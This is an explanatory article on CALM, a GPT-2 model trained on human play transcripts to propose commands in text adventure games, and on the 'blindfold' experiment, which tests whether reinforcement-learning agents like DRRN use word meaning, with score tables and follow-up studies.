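# Karthik Narasimhan's Princeton text-game agents: CALM and the test of whether agents use meaning

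## Text games and the agents that played them before 2020

Karthik Narasimhan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his group published two papers with Matthew Hausknecht of Microsoft Research about programs that play text games. These games describe their world in words, and the player types short commands. In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) trained a language model on records of human play to propose commands to a game-playing program, or agent. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) replaced all the text in the games with meaningless codes and found that a standard agent scored about as well as before. Both papers built on games, software and a learning agent that existed by the start of 2020.

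### The living room in Zork I

Will Crowther wrote the first text adventure, *Colossal Cave*, for a mainframe computer in 1976, according to Atkinson, Baier and colleagues (2018), *The Text-Based Adventure AI Competition*. In *Zork I*, one of the best-known games that followed, the player searches for treasure in a white house and the dungeon below it. Early in the game the player enters a living room, described as having a doorway to the east, a wooden door to the west that "appears to be nailed shut", a trophy case, and an oriental rug in the middle of the floor. Nothing in the description suggests that the rug matters, but typing "move rug" uncovers a trap door. The player can then type "open trap" to open it and "down" to reach the cellar, which earns 25 of the game's 350 points.

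People get through this room using ordinary knowledge, such as that a nailed door probably won't open and a rug can hide something. Programs start without that knowledge. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Interactive Fiction Games* that an artificial agent has "no reason to prefer opening a chest to eating it". This gap drew researchers to the games if they wanted agents that read and act in language, and the built-in score gave them an easy way to measure progress.

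Atkinson and colleagues had the further reason that a player of a text game must first work out which actions exist. In most games used as tests, the possible moves are known in advance, and the program only has to choose well among them. They traced the distinction to John McCarthy, who in the 1960s separated whether a sequence of actions would reach a goal from whether an agent could find out that those actions were available.

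Narasimhan began working on text games at MIT. *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay, 2015) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error which actions lead to reward. One neural network turned each description into a vector (a list of numbers), and another scored the possible verbs and objects. In the larger of two game worlds, the agent completed 96% of its quests, against 82% for a version that ignored word order and 5% for random play. For the smaller world, a house with four rooms, the researchers wrote deliberately awkward quests such as "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now", so that an agent reacting to the word "sleepy" would end up in the wrong room. They were therefore already concerned with whether agents use the meaning of text. But each command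 in these worlds had only one verb and one object, and the agent had at most 222 commands to choose from.

### The game as a decision process

Researchers write a text game as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made one after another with incomplete information. The model has six parts, (S, T, A, O, R, γ):

- S is the set of states. A state s records everything about the game at one moment: where the player stands, what lies in each room, whether the trap door is open.
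- A is the set of commands a that the player can type.
- T is the transition function. It gives the next state, s′ = T(s, a), from the present state and the command alone.
- O is the set of texts o that the game prints.
- R is the reward function. It gives the points earned by a command, r = R(s, a).
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later point counts compared with a point now.

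"Partially observable" means that the player sees only the observation o, never the state s. The trap door in the living room is part of the state from the first move, but the text doesn't mention it until the player moves the rug.

An admissible action (some papers say "valid action") is a command that the game can parse and that changes the state, so that T(s, a) ≠ s. In the living room, "open case" is admissible, but "north a" is not because the game cannot parse it. "Look" is also strictly inadmissible because it produces a useful description without changing the state.

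Few commands pass this test. *Zork I* recognises 697 words, so there are 697⁴, or about 236 billion, possible four-word commands. For a vocabulary of roughly that size, Hausknecht and colleagues suggest that perhaps 100 million four-word commands would parse and perhaps a hundred would be admissible at a given moment. An agent that typed random words would almost never change anything in the game, so it would almost never receive a reward to learn from.

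### Jericho and its handicap

The same paper introduced Jericho, a Microsoft Research framework that lets programs play human-written text games and passes them the game's score as a reward. Jericho reduces the number of possible commands in two ways. The milder one uses templates, command patterns with at most two blanks, such as "put … in …". *Zork I* has 237 templates, so an agent that picks one and fills the blanks from the game's 697-word vocabulary has 237 × 697², or about 115 million, commands to choose from. That is about two thousand times fewer than without templates, but still far too many to try.

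The stronger aid is the handicap, an option that gives the agent the list of admissible actions at every step. Jericho finds them by brute force:

1. It saves the game and lists the objects with which the player can interact.
2. It fills every template with every combination of those objects.
3. It runs each resulting command in the actual game and checks whether the game's internal record of objects and places has changed.
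4. If there was a change, it adds the command to the list. It then restores the saved game and tries the next one.

With ten objects within reach, this can take up to 237 × 10², or 23,700, trials for a single move. The procedure occasionally misses an admissible action whose effect shows up elsewhere in the game's memory. It also needs access to the game's internals, which a human player does not have. Jericho offers other handicaps, such as a fixed random seed that makes every run unfold identically. Its makers ask researchers to report which handicaps they use.

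A transcript in the Jericho paper shows how much the list helps the agent. In the living room, with a leaflet in hand, the agent gets nine commands: push rug, take all, open trophy, east, turn on lantern, take antiquity, put down leaflet, throw leaflet at lantern, and take lantern. None of them involves the nailed door, because no command that Jericho tried on it changed anything. The agent doesn't have to understand "nailed shut" or think of moving the rug. The list can even reveal hidden state. Yao and colleagues point out in the blindfold paper that if it includes "unlock box", there must be a locked box. So the handicap removes most of what Atkinson and colleagues had found interesting about text games, the need to discover what one can do. The agent only has to learn which of about ten commands leads to points.

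### How DRRN chooses and learns

The agent in both Princeton papers is the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network, or DRRN. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for games that print a menu of options, at most nine in the two games tested. The handicap in effect turns every Jericho game into a menu game, which is why DRRN was so easy to apply to them.

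At each step the agent has an observation o and a list of candidate commands. One neural network, the encoder fₒ, turns the observation into a vector. A separate encoder, fₐ, does the same for each command, since a room description and a two-word order are very different kinds of text. A function g then combines the two vectors into a single number:

Q(o, a) = g(fₒ(o), fₐ(a))

This is the Q-value, the agent's estimate of the total future reward, discounted by γ, if it takes action a now. In the original DRRN, the encoders took word counts as input and g was a simple product of the two vectors. The Jericho and Princeton versions use recurrent networks, which process words in order.

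The agent does not always take the command with the highest Q-value, because it would then never find out whether another was better. It draws a command at random, with probabilities given by the softmax formula, where the sum runs over all the candidates a′:

π(a | o) = exp(Q(o, a)) / Σ exp(Q(o, a′))

In the living-room transcript, "push rug" has a Q-value of 23.47, "take all" 23.46, "open trophy" 21.44 and "east" 21.21. Applied to all nine values, the formula gives "push rug" a probability of 43%, "take all" 42%, "open trophy" 6% and "east" 4%. The three lowest-rated commands, including "throw leaflet at lantern", have a combined probability of less than 0.1%.

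After each move the agent stores what happened as a tuple (o, a, r, o′), where o′ is the next observation. During training it draws stored moves at random and adjusts its networks to reduce the temporal-difference loss:

L = (r + γ · max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a))²

The last term is the estimate before the move. The first two terms, the reward received and the value of the best command now available, together form a better-informed estimate from one step later. The loss is zero when the two estimates agree.

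The Q-values in the transcript agree closely with one another. Going down through the trap door has a Q-value of 31.94 and earns the agent 25 points, and the best command in the dark cellar has a Q-value of 7.35. With γ = 0.9, the value that He and colleagues used, the reward plus the discounted later Q-value is 25 + 0.9 × 7.35 = 31.6, which is close to 31.94. The three moves before that earned nothing but still have high Q-values: 23.47 for pushing the rug, 26.00 for opening the trap door, and 28.88 for picking up the sword and lantern. Each is roughly nine-tenths of the next because the reward for reaching the cellar has spread back, one move at a time, to pushing the rug.

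This procedure doesn't require the encoders to capture what a text means. The loss falls whenever the agent outputs the right number for a pair of texts, which it could do by treating each description as a label. He and colleagues thought that DRRN did more than this. They had two people reword the commands in one of their games and ran the trained agent on the new wording, and its average reward fell only slightly, from 11.2 to 10.5. This is evidence that the agent tolerates a change of phrasing, but it is weaker evidence of understanding, since more than four-fifths of the words in the new commands were already in the agent's vocabulary and the scene descriptions stayed the same. The experiment with meaningless codes was a much harsher test.

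DRRN is also practical only with a short list of candidate commands, because the sum in its softmax and the maximum in its loss both run over every candidate. This is easy with nine commands and infeasible with 236 billion. Before CALM, the handicap supplied the short list.

### Scores, and two other agents

Games award points on different scales, with a maximum of 7 in *Zork III* and 350 in *Zork I*, so researchers compare agents by normalised score, which is the points scored divided by the game's maximum. In the Jericho paper, DRRN averaged 32.6 out of 350 points in *Zork I*, a normalised score of 9.3%. Its mean over the whole set of games was 10.7%, compared with 1.8% for an agent that picked at random from a few stock commands such as "north" and "take all".

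These averages are rough. The game *Advent* starts the player with 36 of its 350 points, so an agent that achieves nothing still gets 10%. DRRN reached 55% in *Detective*, one of the easiest games, and scored zero in several others. A difference of a percentage point or two between agents may be due to just one or two games.

The CALM paper uses two other agents as comparisons. One is NAIL (Hausknecht, Loynd and colleagues, 2019), which plays by hand-written rules, with separate modules for examining objects, picking them up, trying out commands on them and moving between rooms. It uses no handicap and does not train on the game it plays. NAIL won a 2018 competition on twenty games that were new to it.

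KG-A2C, introduced in *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020), builds a knowledge graph from the game's text. The graph is a network of facts, such as which objects are in which room, and the agent fills Jericho's templates mostly with objects from it. During training it relies on the handicap of being given a list of admissible actions, and a version without that list scored no points.

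KG-A2C averaged 34 points in *Zork I*, close to DRRN. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht also asked ten people who knew the genre to play *Zork I* for the first time. Five got to about 40 points before a troll killed them, three died with 5 to 15, and two reached about 70. The agents' scores fall within the range of these human beginners, but DRRN reached its score only after 1.6 million training moves with the handicap. The agents tended to stop improving at the same place, after collecting most of the points available without fighting the troll.

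In 2019, an agent for these games either followed hand-written rules or learned with the help of a list that human players don't get. Shunyu Yao, the first author of both Princeton papers, began his doctorate that year. In his dissertation, *Language Agents* (2024), Yao recalls telling Narasimhan that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had just released, "should just solve text games". Narasimhan answered "Sure", and the project became CALM. Yao added in 2024 that *Zork I* was still unsolved.

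## CALM: a language model that proposes commands

Yao and colleagues first asked GPT-2 for commands without any further training, and it produced nothing that a text game could parse. They then trained it on records of people playing text games and named the result CALM, the Contextual Action Language Model. CALM replaces Jericho's handicap and supplies the short list of commands from which DRRN chooses.

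### The ClubFloyd transcripts

The records come from ClubFloyd, a group that began meeting online weekly in 2007 to play text games together. According to IFWiki's article *ClubFloyd*, the players chat as they play, and anyone can send a command to the bot Floyd, which relays it to the game. The club's founder keeps a transcript of each session on a website.

With the founder's permission, Yao and colleagues collected 426 transcripts covering 590 games. The players knew the genre but often didn't know the particular game, so they got stuck and made mistakes. In a session of *9:05*, a player whose character is sitting in a car types "south" and learns that they have to get out first. The player then tries "put car in reverse", which fails, and "drive", which works.

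The researchers stripped out the chat and the commands for saving, loading and using menus. They removed typos, spelled out abbreviations such as "x" for "examine", and dropped commands the game's parser had not recognised. They kept unhelpful commands like "put car in reverse". This left 223,527 pairs of a context and the command a person typed next. The context is the last two observations and the command between them.

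Jericho comes with a walkthrough for each game, an optimal list of commands for winning it. Yao and colleagues kept the walkthroughs for testing. Training on them would have given CALM better examples but far fewer, since they average 98 moves, compared with 360 per game in the transcripts, and their vocabulary is a quarter the size. Yao and colleagues also left out the ClubFloyd transcripts of games in the test set, including *9:05*, leaving 193,588 pairs. They trained CALM on the first 90% and used the rest to check it.

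### From context to candidate list

The version of GPT-2 in CALM has 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and OpenAI had already trained it on a large collection of web text. It processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a context c, it gives a command a with m tokens the probability

p(a | c) = p(a¹ | c) · p(a² | a¹, c) · … · p(aᵐ | a¹, …, aᵐ⁻¹, c)

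Training on ClubFloyd lowers the average of −log p(a | c) over all the pairs, which makes the commands people typed more probable. After three passes through the data, the model's most probable command matched the human's in 16% of held-out cases. This figure understates the quality of the model's commands, since several commands make sense in most situations and the human's was not always a good one.

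During play, CALM generates 30 commands with beam search, which builds commands token by token and keeps the 40 most probable beginnings at each step. A small text classifier then predicts from the game's replies which candidates are inadmissible, and the agent drops them. DRRN works as before, except that the sum in its softmax and the maximum in its loss run over CALM's candidates.

The agent still gets some help that a human player does not, because its observations include the output of "look" and "inventory" at every step. Hausknecht and colleagues obtained this output by saving the game, typing the two commands and restoring it, so the commands used no moves. They count this as a handicap too.

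Yao and colleagues print part of a game of *Zork I* move by move. At one point the agent stands behind the white house, next to a slightly ajar window, with a jewelled egg on the ground. Fourteen candidate commands remain. DRRN gives "open window" a Q-value of 19.91. The next five are "take it", "get egg", "get encrusted egg", "eat egg" and "take egg", with values from 16.52 down to 16.25. The rest include "take all" and five compass directions. The lead of 3.39 makes "open window" about 30 times as likely to be chosen as "take it" and gives it a probability of 86% among all fourteen. The agent opens the window and on the next move climbs into the kitchen, which earns 10 points.

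"Eat egg" is on the list because the agent had found the egg in a tree five moves earlier. CALM had proposed three plausible commands for it, and DRRN rated them almost equally: "get egg" at 17.03, "take egg" at 17.02 and "eat egg" at 16.99. The agent typed "eat egg". The game automatically picked up the egg and awarded five points, but didn't let the agent eat it.

### The n-gram version

To find out how much a modern language model adds, Yao and colleagues built a second CALM around a bigram model, which only counts how often one word follows another in the ClubFloyd commands:

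p(aⁱ | aⁱ⁻¹) = (count(aⁱ⁻¹, aⁱ) + α) / (count(aⁱ⁻¹) + α|V|)

Here |V| is the size of the vocabulary and α is a small constant that gives unseen pairs a nonzero probability. The program combines verbs from the training commands with nouns from the current observation, ranks the results by this formula, and adds 13 one-word moves such as "north". The observation affects the list only through its nouns. Most of the commands are one verb and one noun, whereas GPT-2 can propose longer ones such as "put sword in case".

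The walkthroughs allow a comparison of the two versions without reinforcement learning. With 15 candidates, the GPT-2 and n-gram versions each found about 30% of the admissible actions. With 30 candidates, GPT-2 found another 10%, while the n-gram version improved little. At 30, GPT-2's list also contained the walkthrough's next command in 20% more of the game states.

GPT-2's lists can still miss the one command the player needs. In the *Zork I* walkthrough, just after the player takes the sword in the living room, its 30 candidates include "get rug", "wear sword" and "get statue" (there is no statue), but nothing that would move the rug off the trap door. When the agent played the game and had just taken the sword but was carrying different items, the list did include "move rug". So an irrelevant detail, such as a knife or a rope in the player's bag, may affect whether the agent can find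 the trap door on that turn.

### Scores on 28 games

Yao and colleagues tested CALM on 28 Jericho games. For each game they trained five DRRN agents for a million steps each and averaged the scores from the last 100 rounds. The language model had not been trained on these games, but each DRRN agent was trained and tested on the same game.

| Agent | Uses the list of admissible actions? | Mean normalised score |
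|---|---|---|
| CALM (GPT-2) | No | 9.4% |
| CALM (n-gram) | No | 5.5% |
| NAIL | No | 5.6% |
| KG-A2C | In training | 10.8% |
| DRRN | At every step | 13.0% |

These scores are low. CALM averaged 30.4 points in *Zork I*, while following the walkthrough earns 102 in the first 100 moves, according to Guo, Yu and colleagues' *Interactive Fiction Game Playing as Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension with Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

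The paper's main result is a 69% relative improvement over NAIL, the best earlier agent without the handicap. But NAIL played each game for only 1,000 steps with no training on it, whereas CALM's agent had practised. Three games, *Detective*, *Inhumane* and *Snacktime*, account for all of the improvement. Over the other 25, CALM's losses, mostly in *Temple* and *Zork III*, cancel out its gains, mostly in *Library*.

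The more surprising claim is that CALM beat both DRRN and KG-A2C on eight of the 28 games, even though those agents had the handicap. In five of the eight, its lead is less than 1% of the maximum score. The large wins are in the same three games as before.

### The DRRN scores in 2020 and 2021

The claim depends on how good the handicapped agents were. Yao and colleagues took most of their DRRN scores from the Jericho paper, but for four games the DRRN column contains the higher scores of Template-DQN, another agent from that paper, which fills in Jericho's command templates. The column lists 0.7 points for DRRN in *Inhumane*, 16.8 in *Omniquest*, 9.7 in *Snacktime* and 7.9 in *Temple*. Hausknecht and colleagues had reported 0, 5, 0 and 7.4. Using DRRN's own scores lowers its mean from 13.0% to 11.4%, so the error made CALM look slightly worse than it should have.

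A bigger correction in the opposite direction came in 2021, when Yao and colleagues trained DRRN with the handicap again, on 12 games, for the blindfold paper. It did much better in some of them than before.

| Game (maximum score) | CALM, 2020 | DRRN in the CALM paper | DRRN, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective (360) | 289.7 | 197.8 | 290 |
| Inhumane (90) | 25.7 | 0.7 | 21.1 |
| Snacktime (50) | 19.4 | 9.7 | not tested |
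| Deephome (300) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 57 |
| Zork I (350) | 30.4 | 32.6 | 39.4 |
| Mean normalised score, 12 games of 2021 | 16.6% | 18.5% | 21.1% |

CALM's win in *Detective* disappears, and its lead in *Inhumane* shrinks from 25 points to fewer than five. Guo and colleagues had already reported a score of 317.7 in *Detective* for a different agent with the handicap, at the same conference where the CALM paper appeared. *Snacktime* is the large win that probably stands, because the 2021 paper leaves out games in which DRRN could not score, and *Snacktime* is not among its 12 games.

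The two sets of DRRN scores come from different setups. Hausknecht and colleagues trained on 16 parallel copies of each game, for 1.6 million moves in total, and let the random seed vary. The 2021 experiment used eight copies, 100,000 steps, a fixed seed and three runs instead of five. A fixed seed makes a game with random events easier, but it is unlikely to explain the jumps in *Detective* and *Inhumane*, which the Jericho paper does not list among the games whose solution depends on the seed. When Yao and colleagues let the seed vary in 2021, scores dropped mainly in *Dragon*, *Zork I* and *Zork III*. A difference in the training code or settings is a more likely cause, but neither paper identifies one.

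This also weakens Yao and colleagues' suggestion that CALM speeds up learning because it leaves out admissible but pointless commands that no person would type, such as "throw egg at sword". That may be true in some games, but in *Detective* DRRN did just as well with the pointless commands on its list.

### Which parts of CALM matter

Yao and colleagues also changed one part of the system at a time:

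| Version of CALM (GPT-2) | Mean normalised score |
|---|---|
| Standard, 30 candidates | 9.4% |
| No pre-training on web text | 6.8% |
| 20% of the transcripts | 8.1% |
| 50% of the transcripts | 8.4% |
| Transcripts of some test games added | 10.9% |
| 10 candidates | 5.6% |
| 20 candidates | 9.6% |
| 40 candidates | 9.2% |
| Random choice among 30 candidates | 1.8% |

They ran most of these variants only once per game. With 20% of the transcripts, the score in *Snacktime* fell to zero, which accounts for the whole drop from 9.4% to 8.1%. The loss without pre-training comes mostly from *Snacktime* and *Inhumane*, although the score in *Zork I* also fell, from 30.4 to 11.3. The results are therefore decent evidence that pre-training helps, but weak evidence that CALM needs all of the transcripts.

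The number of candidates has a clearer effect. With ten, CALM scores lower in many games and does about as well as the n-gram version. GPT-2's top ten are usually common commands such as "east" and "get object", which a bigram model can also produce. Its more complex proposals come further down the list.

Adding eight transcripts of test games raised the mean to 10.9%, but the gain apparently did not come from memorised solutions. *Temple* and *Deephome* improved although their transcripts were not among the eight, while *9:05* and *Moonlit* stayed at zero even though their transcripts were included.

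Choosing at random among the candidates scores 1.8%, the same as the agent in the Jericho paper that picked from a few stock commands. Letting the language model choose is no better. Vaithilingam Sudhakar, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model-In-The-Loop*, had GPT-2 play its most probable command in ten games, and it averaged 1.1%, scoring zero in most. CALM narrows the search enough for DRRN to handle, but nearly all the skill in choosing comes from practice on the game.

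DRRN does not make full use of what it finds, either. If the CALM agent could reliably repeat the best play it found in training, its mean score would be 14.7%. Yao and colleagues note that this is higher than any score in their comparison, including DRRN's 13.0% with the handicap. But they are comparing CALM's best rounds with DRRN's average ones. In the 2021 experiment, DRRN's best scores averaged 38% and its final scores 21%, so the handicapped agent also fails to repeat much of what it discovers.

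An agent can do well without a language model if it has Jericho's list of admissible commands during training. In *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games*, Ryu, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained a network with fewer than two million parameters that fills in templates. In training it sometimes played a random command from the list, and in testing it had to produce its own. It averaged 33% on ten games, against 15% for CALM. Ryu and colleagues consider the comparison fair because all the earlier methods, they write, used admissible actions to train either the language model or the agent. That is wrong about CALM, which learned from human transcripts and never had Jericho's list. Their result shows how valuable the list is in training, but their method can't replace CALM in games where the list isn't available.

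### Updating the language model during play

Only DRRN learns while the agent plays. Yao and colleagues kept GPT-2 frozen because they expected further training to fit it to one game and damage its general knowledge of how people play. As a result, GPT-2's candidate commands do not improve with practice.

Two later projects dropped this restriction. *Self-imitation Learning for Action Generation in Text-based Games* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the language model to each game using the agent's own most valuable past play. It also pruned the candidates based on the model's confidence in a given situation.

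Vaithilingam Sudhakar and colleagues started from CALM and paused the game every 2,000 to 20,000 steps to train GPT-2 on moves the agent had made. The choice of moves made a large difference. Over ten games, their rerun of frozen CALM averaged 20.1%. Training on moves of all kinds lowered this to 19.1%, and favouring moves that led to reward raised it only to between 20.6% and 20.9%. The best method favoured moves that either increased the score or took the player to a new location, and it reached 24.0%. But it relies on Jericho to read the player's location from inside the game, and the researchers treat it as a loose upper bound.

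They also describe the gain as about 53%, the average of the relative gains in each game. *Dragon* counts as an improvement of 200% because its score rose from 0.1 to 0.3 out of 25. On the normalised scale the gain is 3.9 percentage points, and more than half of that comes from *Inhumane*.

Updating may be more useful for reducing how much human data CALM needs. With a tenth of the ClubFloyd transcripts, frozen CALM averaged 18.5% and the best updated version averaged 21.8%, which is higher than frozen CALM's average with all the transcripts.

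The concern about fitting the model to one game was justified. Vaithilingam Sudhakar and colleagues updated a GPT-2 on *Zork I*, then continued training it on four other games. Even the best method scored 0 in *Inhumane*, compared with 24.8 for frozen CALM, and 1 in *Ztuu*, compared with 3.8. The score in *Zork III* stayed the same, and the score in *Ludicorp* rose slightly, from 10.4 to 11.9. They also measured how similar the games' commands and texts were to those of *Zork I*, but neither measure predicted which games' scores would fall.

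## The blindfold experiment: playing without the meaning of words

DRRN's scores do not show whether it uses the meaning of words or only distinguishes one text from another. To test how much meaning matters, Yao and colleagues removed DRRN's access to it in two ways and compared the scores. The agent had Jericho's list of admissible actions throughout.

They suggest people would probably find the games unplayable with codes in place of the text, though they didn't test this on anyone. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) provides some related evidence from a video game in which the player has to fetch a key, open a door and avoid spikes. When plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures of these objects, people did worse and took significantly longer to get from the key to the door. Those players could still see where everything was, so a text game in code would presumably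 be even harder.

### Three variants of DRRN

Yao and colleagues illustrate the changes with two moves in the living room of *Zork I*. The agent reads one observation and types "move rug", then reads the next and types "open trap".

In the first variant, MIN-OB, the agent sees only the name of its location. Both observations become "Living Room", so the agent can't tell from them that the rug has moved. The commands keep their wording, because Yao and colleagues wanted to see how far an agent could get using the commands alone. They note that a command like "pick gold" usually seems good whatever the situation.

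The second variant, HASH, replaces both the observations and the commands. A hash function h turns a text x into an integer. That integer is the seed for a random number generator G, which outputs a vector:

f̂(x) = G(h(x))

Q(o, a) = g(f̂(o), f̂(a))

The same text always gives the same vector, but changing a single word gives an unrelated one. In the illustration, the living room becomes 0x6fc, "move rug" becomes 0x3a04, the text about the trap door becomes 0x103b, and "open trap" becomes 0x16bb. The agent cannot detect that "take lantern" and "take sword" share a word, but it can still recognise "take lantern" each time the command appears on the list and learn that it tends to lead to reward. The vectors never change during training, so all the learning happens in g, the network that combines them into a Q-value.

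DRRN's encoders generally give texts with similar wording similar vectors, and therefore similar Q-values. The HASH experiment tests whether this helps. HASH takes away less than it might seem to, because the encoders learn only from the temporal-difference loss and DRRN does not begin with a person's knowledge that a trap door probably leads somewhere.

The third variant, INV-DY (short for inverse dynamics), is meant to make DRRN's vectors more meaningful. Since the ordinary encoders only have to produce the right Q-values, they may lose everything else in the text. INV-DY therefore adds two tasks, each with its own loss:

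L_inv = −log p(a | fₒ(o), fₒ(o′))

L_dec = −log p(a | fₐ(a))

For the first, the agent must infer which command led from one observation to the next. For example, given the vectors for the living room before and after the rug moved, it should produce the words "move rug". For the second, it must recover a command's words from the command's vector. Training minimises the sum of these two losses and the usual temporal-difference loss.

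INV-DY also adds L_inv to the game's reward as an exploration bonus. The bonus is large when the agent can't yet tell which command caused a change, so it draws the agent towards parts of the game it hasn't learned well.

### Scores on 12 games

Yao and colleagues trained each variant on 12 Jericho games, with three runs of 100,000 steps per game. They left out games in which DRRN could not score, so they might well have excluded a game in which progress depends on understanding the text.

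The table gives the final score, averaged over the last 100 rounds of training. The maximum score in the bottom row is the best the agent reached at any point in training.

| Game (maximum score) | DRRN | MIN-OB | HASH | INV-DY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balances (51) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Deephome (300) | 57 | 8.5 | 58 | 57.6 |
| Detective (360) | 290 | 86.3 | 290 | 290 |
| Dragon (25) | −5.0 | −5.4 | −5.0 | −2.7 |
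| Enchanter (400) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Inhumane (90) | 21.1 | 12.4 | 21.9 | 19.6 |
| Library (30) | 15.7 | 12.8 | 17 | 16.2 |
| Ludicorp (150) | 12.7 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 13.5 |
| Omniquest (50) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Pentari (70) | 26.5 | 21.7 | 51.9 | 37.2 |
| Zork I (350) | 39.4 | 29 | 35.5 | 43.1 |
| Zork III (7) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean normalised final score | 21% | 12% | 25% | 23% |
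| Mean normalised maximum score | 38% | 35% | 39% | 40% |

HASH has the highest average final score, but 86% of its lead over DRRN comes from *Pentari*. Without that game, HASH averages 20.1% and DRRN 19.6%, which is no real difference with three runs per game. HASH does better than DRRN in five games, equally well in six, and worse only in *Zork I*. The result supports the claim that an agent can do as well without meaning, but not that it does better.

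The *Pentari* score may also depend on the software. Tuyls, Yao and colleagues reran DRRN for *Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games* (2022), using the latest version of Jericho and adding some commands missing from the list of admissible actions. DRRN scored 45.6 in *Pentari*, up from 26.5. They did not rerun HASH, so it isn't clear whether HASH would still outscore DRRN.

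MIN-OB did much worse, although it still had real words. Its maximum scores were close to DRRN's, so it often found good sequences of moves, but it couldn't repeat them reliably. In *Detective* it reached a maximum of 350 points, more than any other variant, but ended with an average of 86.3. An agent that sees only "Living Room" can't tell whether the trap door is open or whether it has the lantern. HASH can tell these situations apart, which helped more in these games than having a few meaningful words.

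### What INV-DY found in Zork I

INV-DY's clearest success was in exploring *Zork I*. Its three runs reached maximum scores of 54, 94 and 113, an average of 87, while no run of any other variant scored above 55. Its average final score was only 43.1, so it rarely repeated its best play.

When Tuyls and colleagues reran the comparison, INV-DY again reached far higher maximum scores than DRRN in *Zork I*, 105 against 55. But its mean final score over the 12 games was slightly lower, at 28.4% against 29.5%. INV-DY does seem to explore better, but its small earlier advantage in final scores may not be real.

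It is also unclear how much of this comes from better use of meaning. INV-DY adds two language tasks and a bonus for exploring, and the bonus might have led the agent to new places regardless of what its vectors represented. Yao and colleagues' released code has separate settings for the three additions, but the paper gives results only for all three together.

Yao and colleagues tested the vectors more directly by moving them to another game. They froze the encoders trained on *Zork I* and trained a new Q-network on *Zork III* for 10,000 steps. With INV-DY's encoders, the agent scored about 1 point out of 7, compared with about 0.4 for agents trained from scratch on *Zork III* for 100,000 steps. HASH, which has no trained encoders to carry over, scored about 0.3. DRRN's encoders did even worse, possibly because they had become too specialised in predicting rewards in *Zork I*. This is better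 evidence that INV-DY learned something general about the language, but it comes from a single pair of closely related games, and the gain is less than one point.

A plot of the vectors for different moments in *Zork I* fits this explanation. DRRN put situations it had never encountered apart from familiar ones, even when both were in the living room. INV-DY put them close together. HASH scattered the living-room vectors at random.

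### Why memorising is enough

An agent can succeed by memorising because it trains and is tested on the same game. With a fixed random seed, the same commands always lead to the same texts, so HASH keeps receiving codes it has seen before. The list of admissible actions keeps the number of choices small. *Zork I* offers at most about fifty per situation, according to Tuyls and colleagues, and often far fewer. The agent can therefore try the commands, remember which ones led to points, and choose them again.

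Yao and colleagues checked whether the fixed seed was responsible by running each game once with a seed that changed every round. The thief in *Zork I* then appeared at unpredictable times, and some game text varied in wording. DRRN, HASH and INV-DY all averaged about 17%. Some randomness therefore lowers scores without favoring the agents that process words, although one run per game is thin evidence.

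They also suggest two reasons why random codes might sometimes work better than trained encoders. First, the codes stay the same, whereas DRRN's vectors shift while the Q-network is learning from them. Second, two nearly identical texts can have very different Q-values. A player who goes down into the cellar with a lantern can explore, but going without one can be fatal, and the two descriptions may differ by only a few words. HASH gives them unrelated vectors from the start, while DRRN has to learn to separate them.

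Yao and colleagues conclude that the usual combination of reinforcement learning and the handicap is a poor way to study language understanding. The agent's only goal is the score in one game, which encourages it to fit that game's rewards, and the handicap's list makes the choices few enough to memorise. They recommend more work on agents without reinforcement learning or without the handicap. They also recommend training on one set of games and testing on another, where memorised codes would be useless.

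### Tests with new words and without the list

They recommend CALM, in which the agent has to generate commands, as one alternative. But they did not run the blindfold test on it, and no one appears to have published such a test since. The test would be harder to run on CALM than in the first experiment. DRRN could receive codes for CALM's candidate commands, but GPT-2 would still need the original text to propose them, so meaning would still shape the list. If GPT-2 also received codes, it could not use what it had learned from web text and human play.

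*Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Khan, Nahim and Ju, 2026) gives some indication of how much the list contributes. On five Jericho games, DRRN averaged 17.6% with the list, and the best agent without it averaged 7.3%. The paper's own version of CALM averaged only 2.4%. That version may not be a fair stand-in for CALM, because it had a tenth as many training steps as the original and, unlike the original, scored nothing in *Zork I*. All of these agents received real words, so the comparison shows that the games are much harder without the list, but not how much meaning would help.

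The closest follow-up to the blindfold test, *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024), keeps the list but changes the words. It compares a hash agent with agents that use pre-trained language models as encoders. The main test was a set of games about tidying a house, where it helps to know that a dirty whisk belongs in the dishwasher. In games of medium difficulty with familiar vocabulary, the hash agent and an agent with ordinary word vectors both scored 0.58 out of 1. With unfamiliar vocabulary, the hash agent fell to 0.15 and the word-vector agent to 0.43, while an agent using the language model ALBERT stayed at about 0.65.

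The hash agent didn't always match the others, even when the words were familiar. In the easy games it scored 0.31, while every other agent scored at least 0.83. So the finding that meaning makes no difference doesn't hold for all games with a list of actions.

Gruppi and colleagues also trained agents on *Zork I* and then reworded its text. The hash agent could no longer score, which was almost inevitable because each reworded text gets a new random code. The results with the language model RoBERTa are more informative. An agent using it kept its score if the researchers had frozen the model during training. When they instead trained the model on the game's rewards, the agent learned less well and did worse on the reworded game. They think that this training damaged the model's knowledge of words and that its shifting vectors made learning harder. This fits the earlier suggestion that HASH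 benefits from having fixed vectors, since a frozen language model provides vectors that are both fixed and meaningful.

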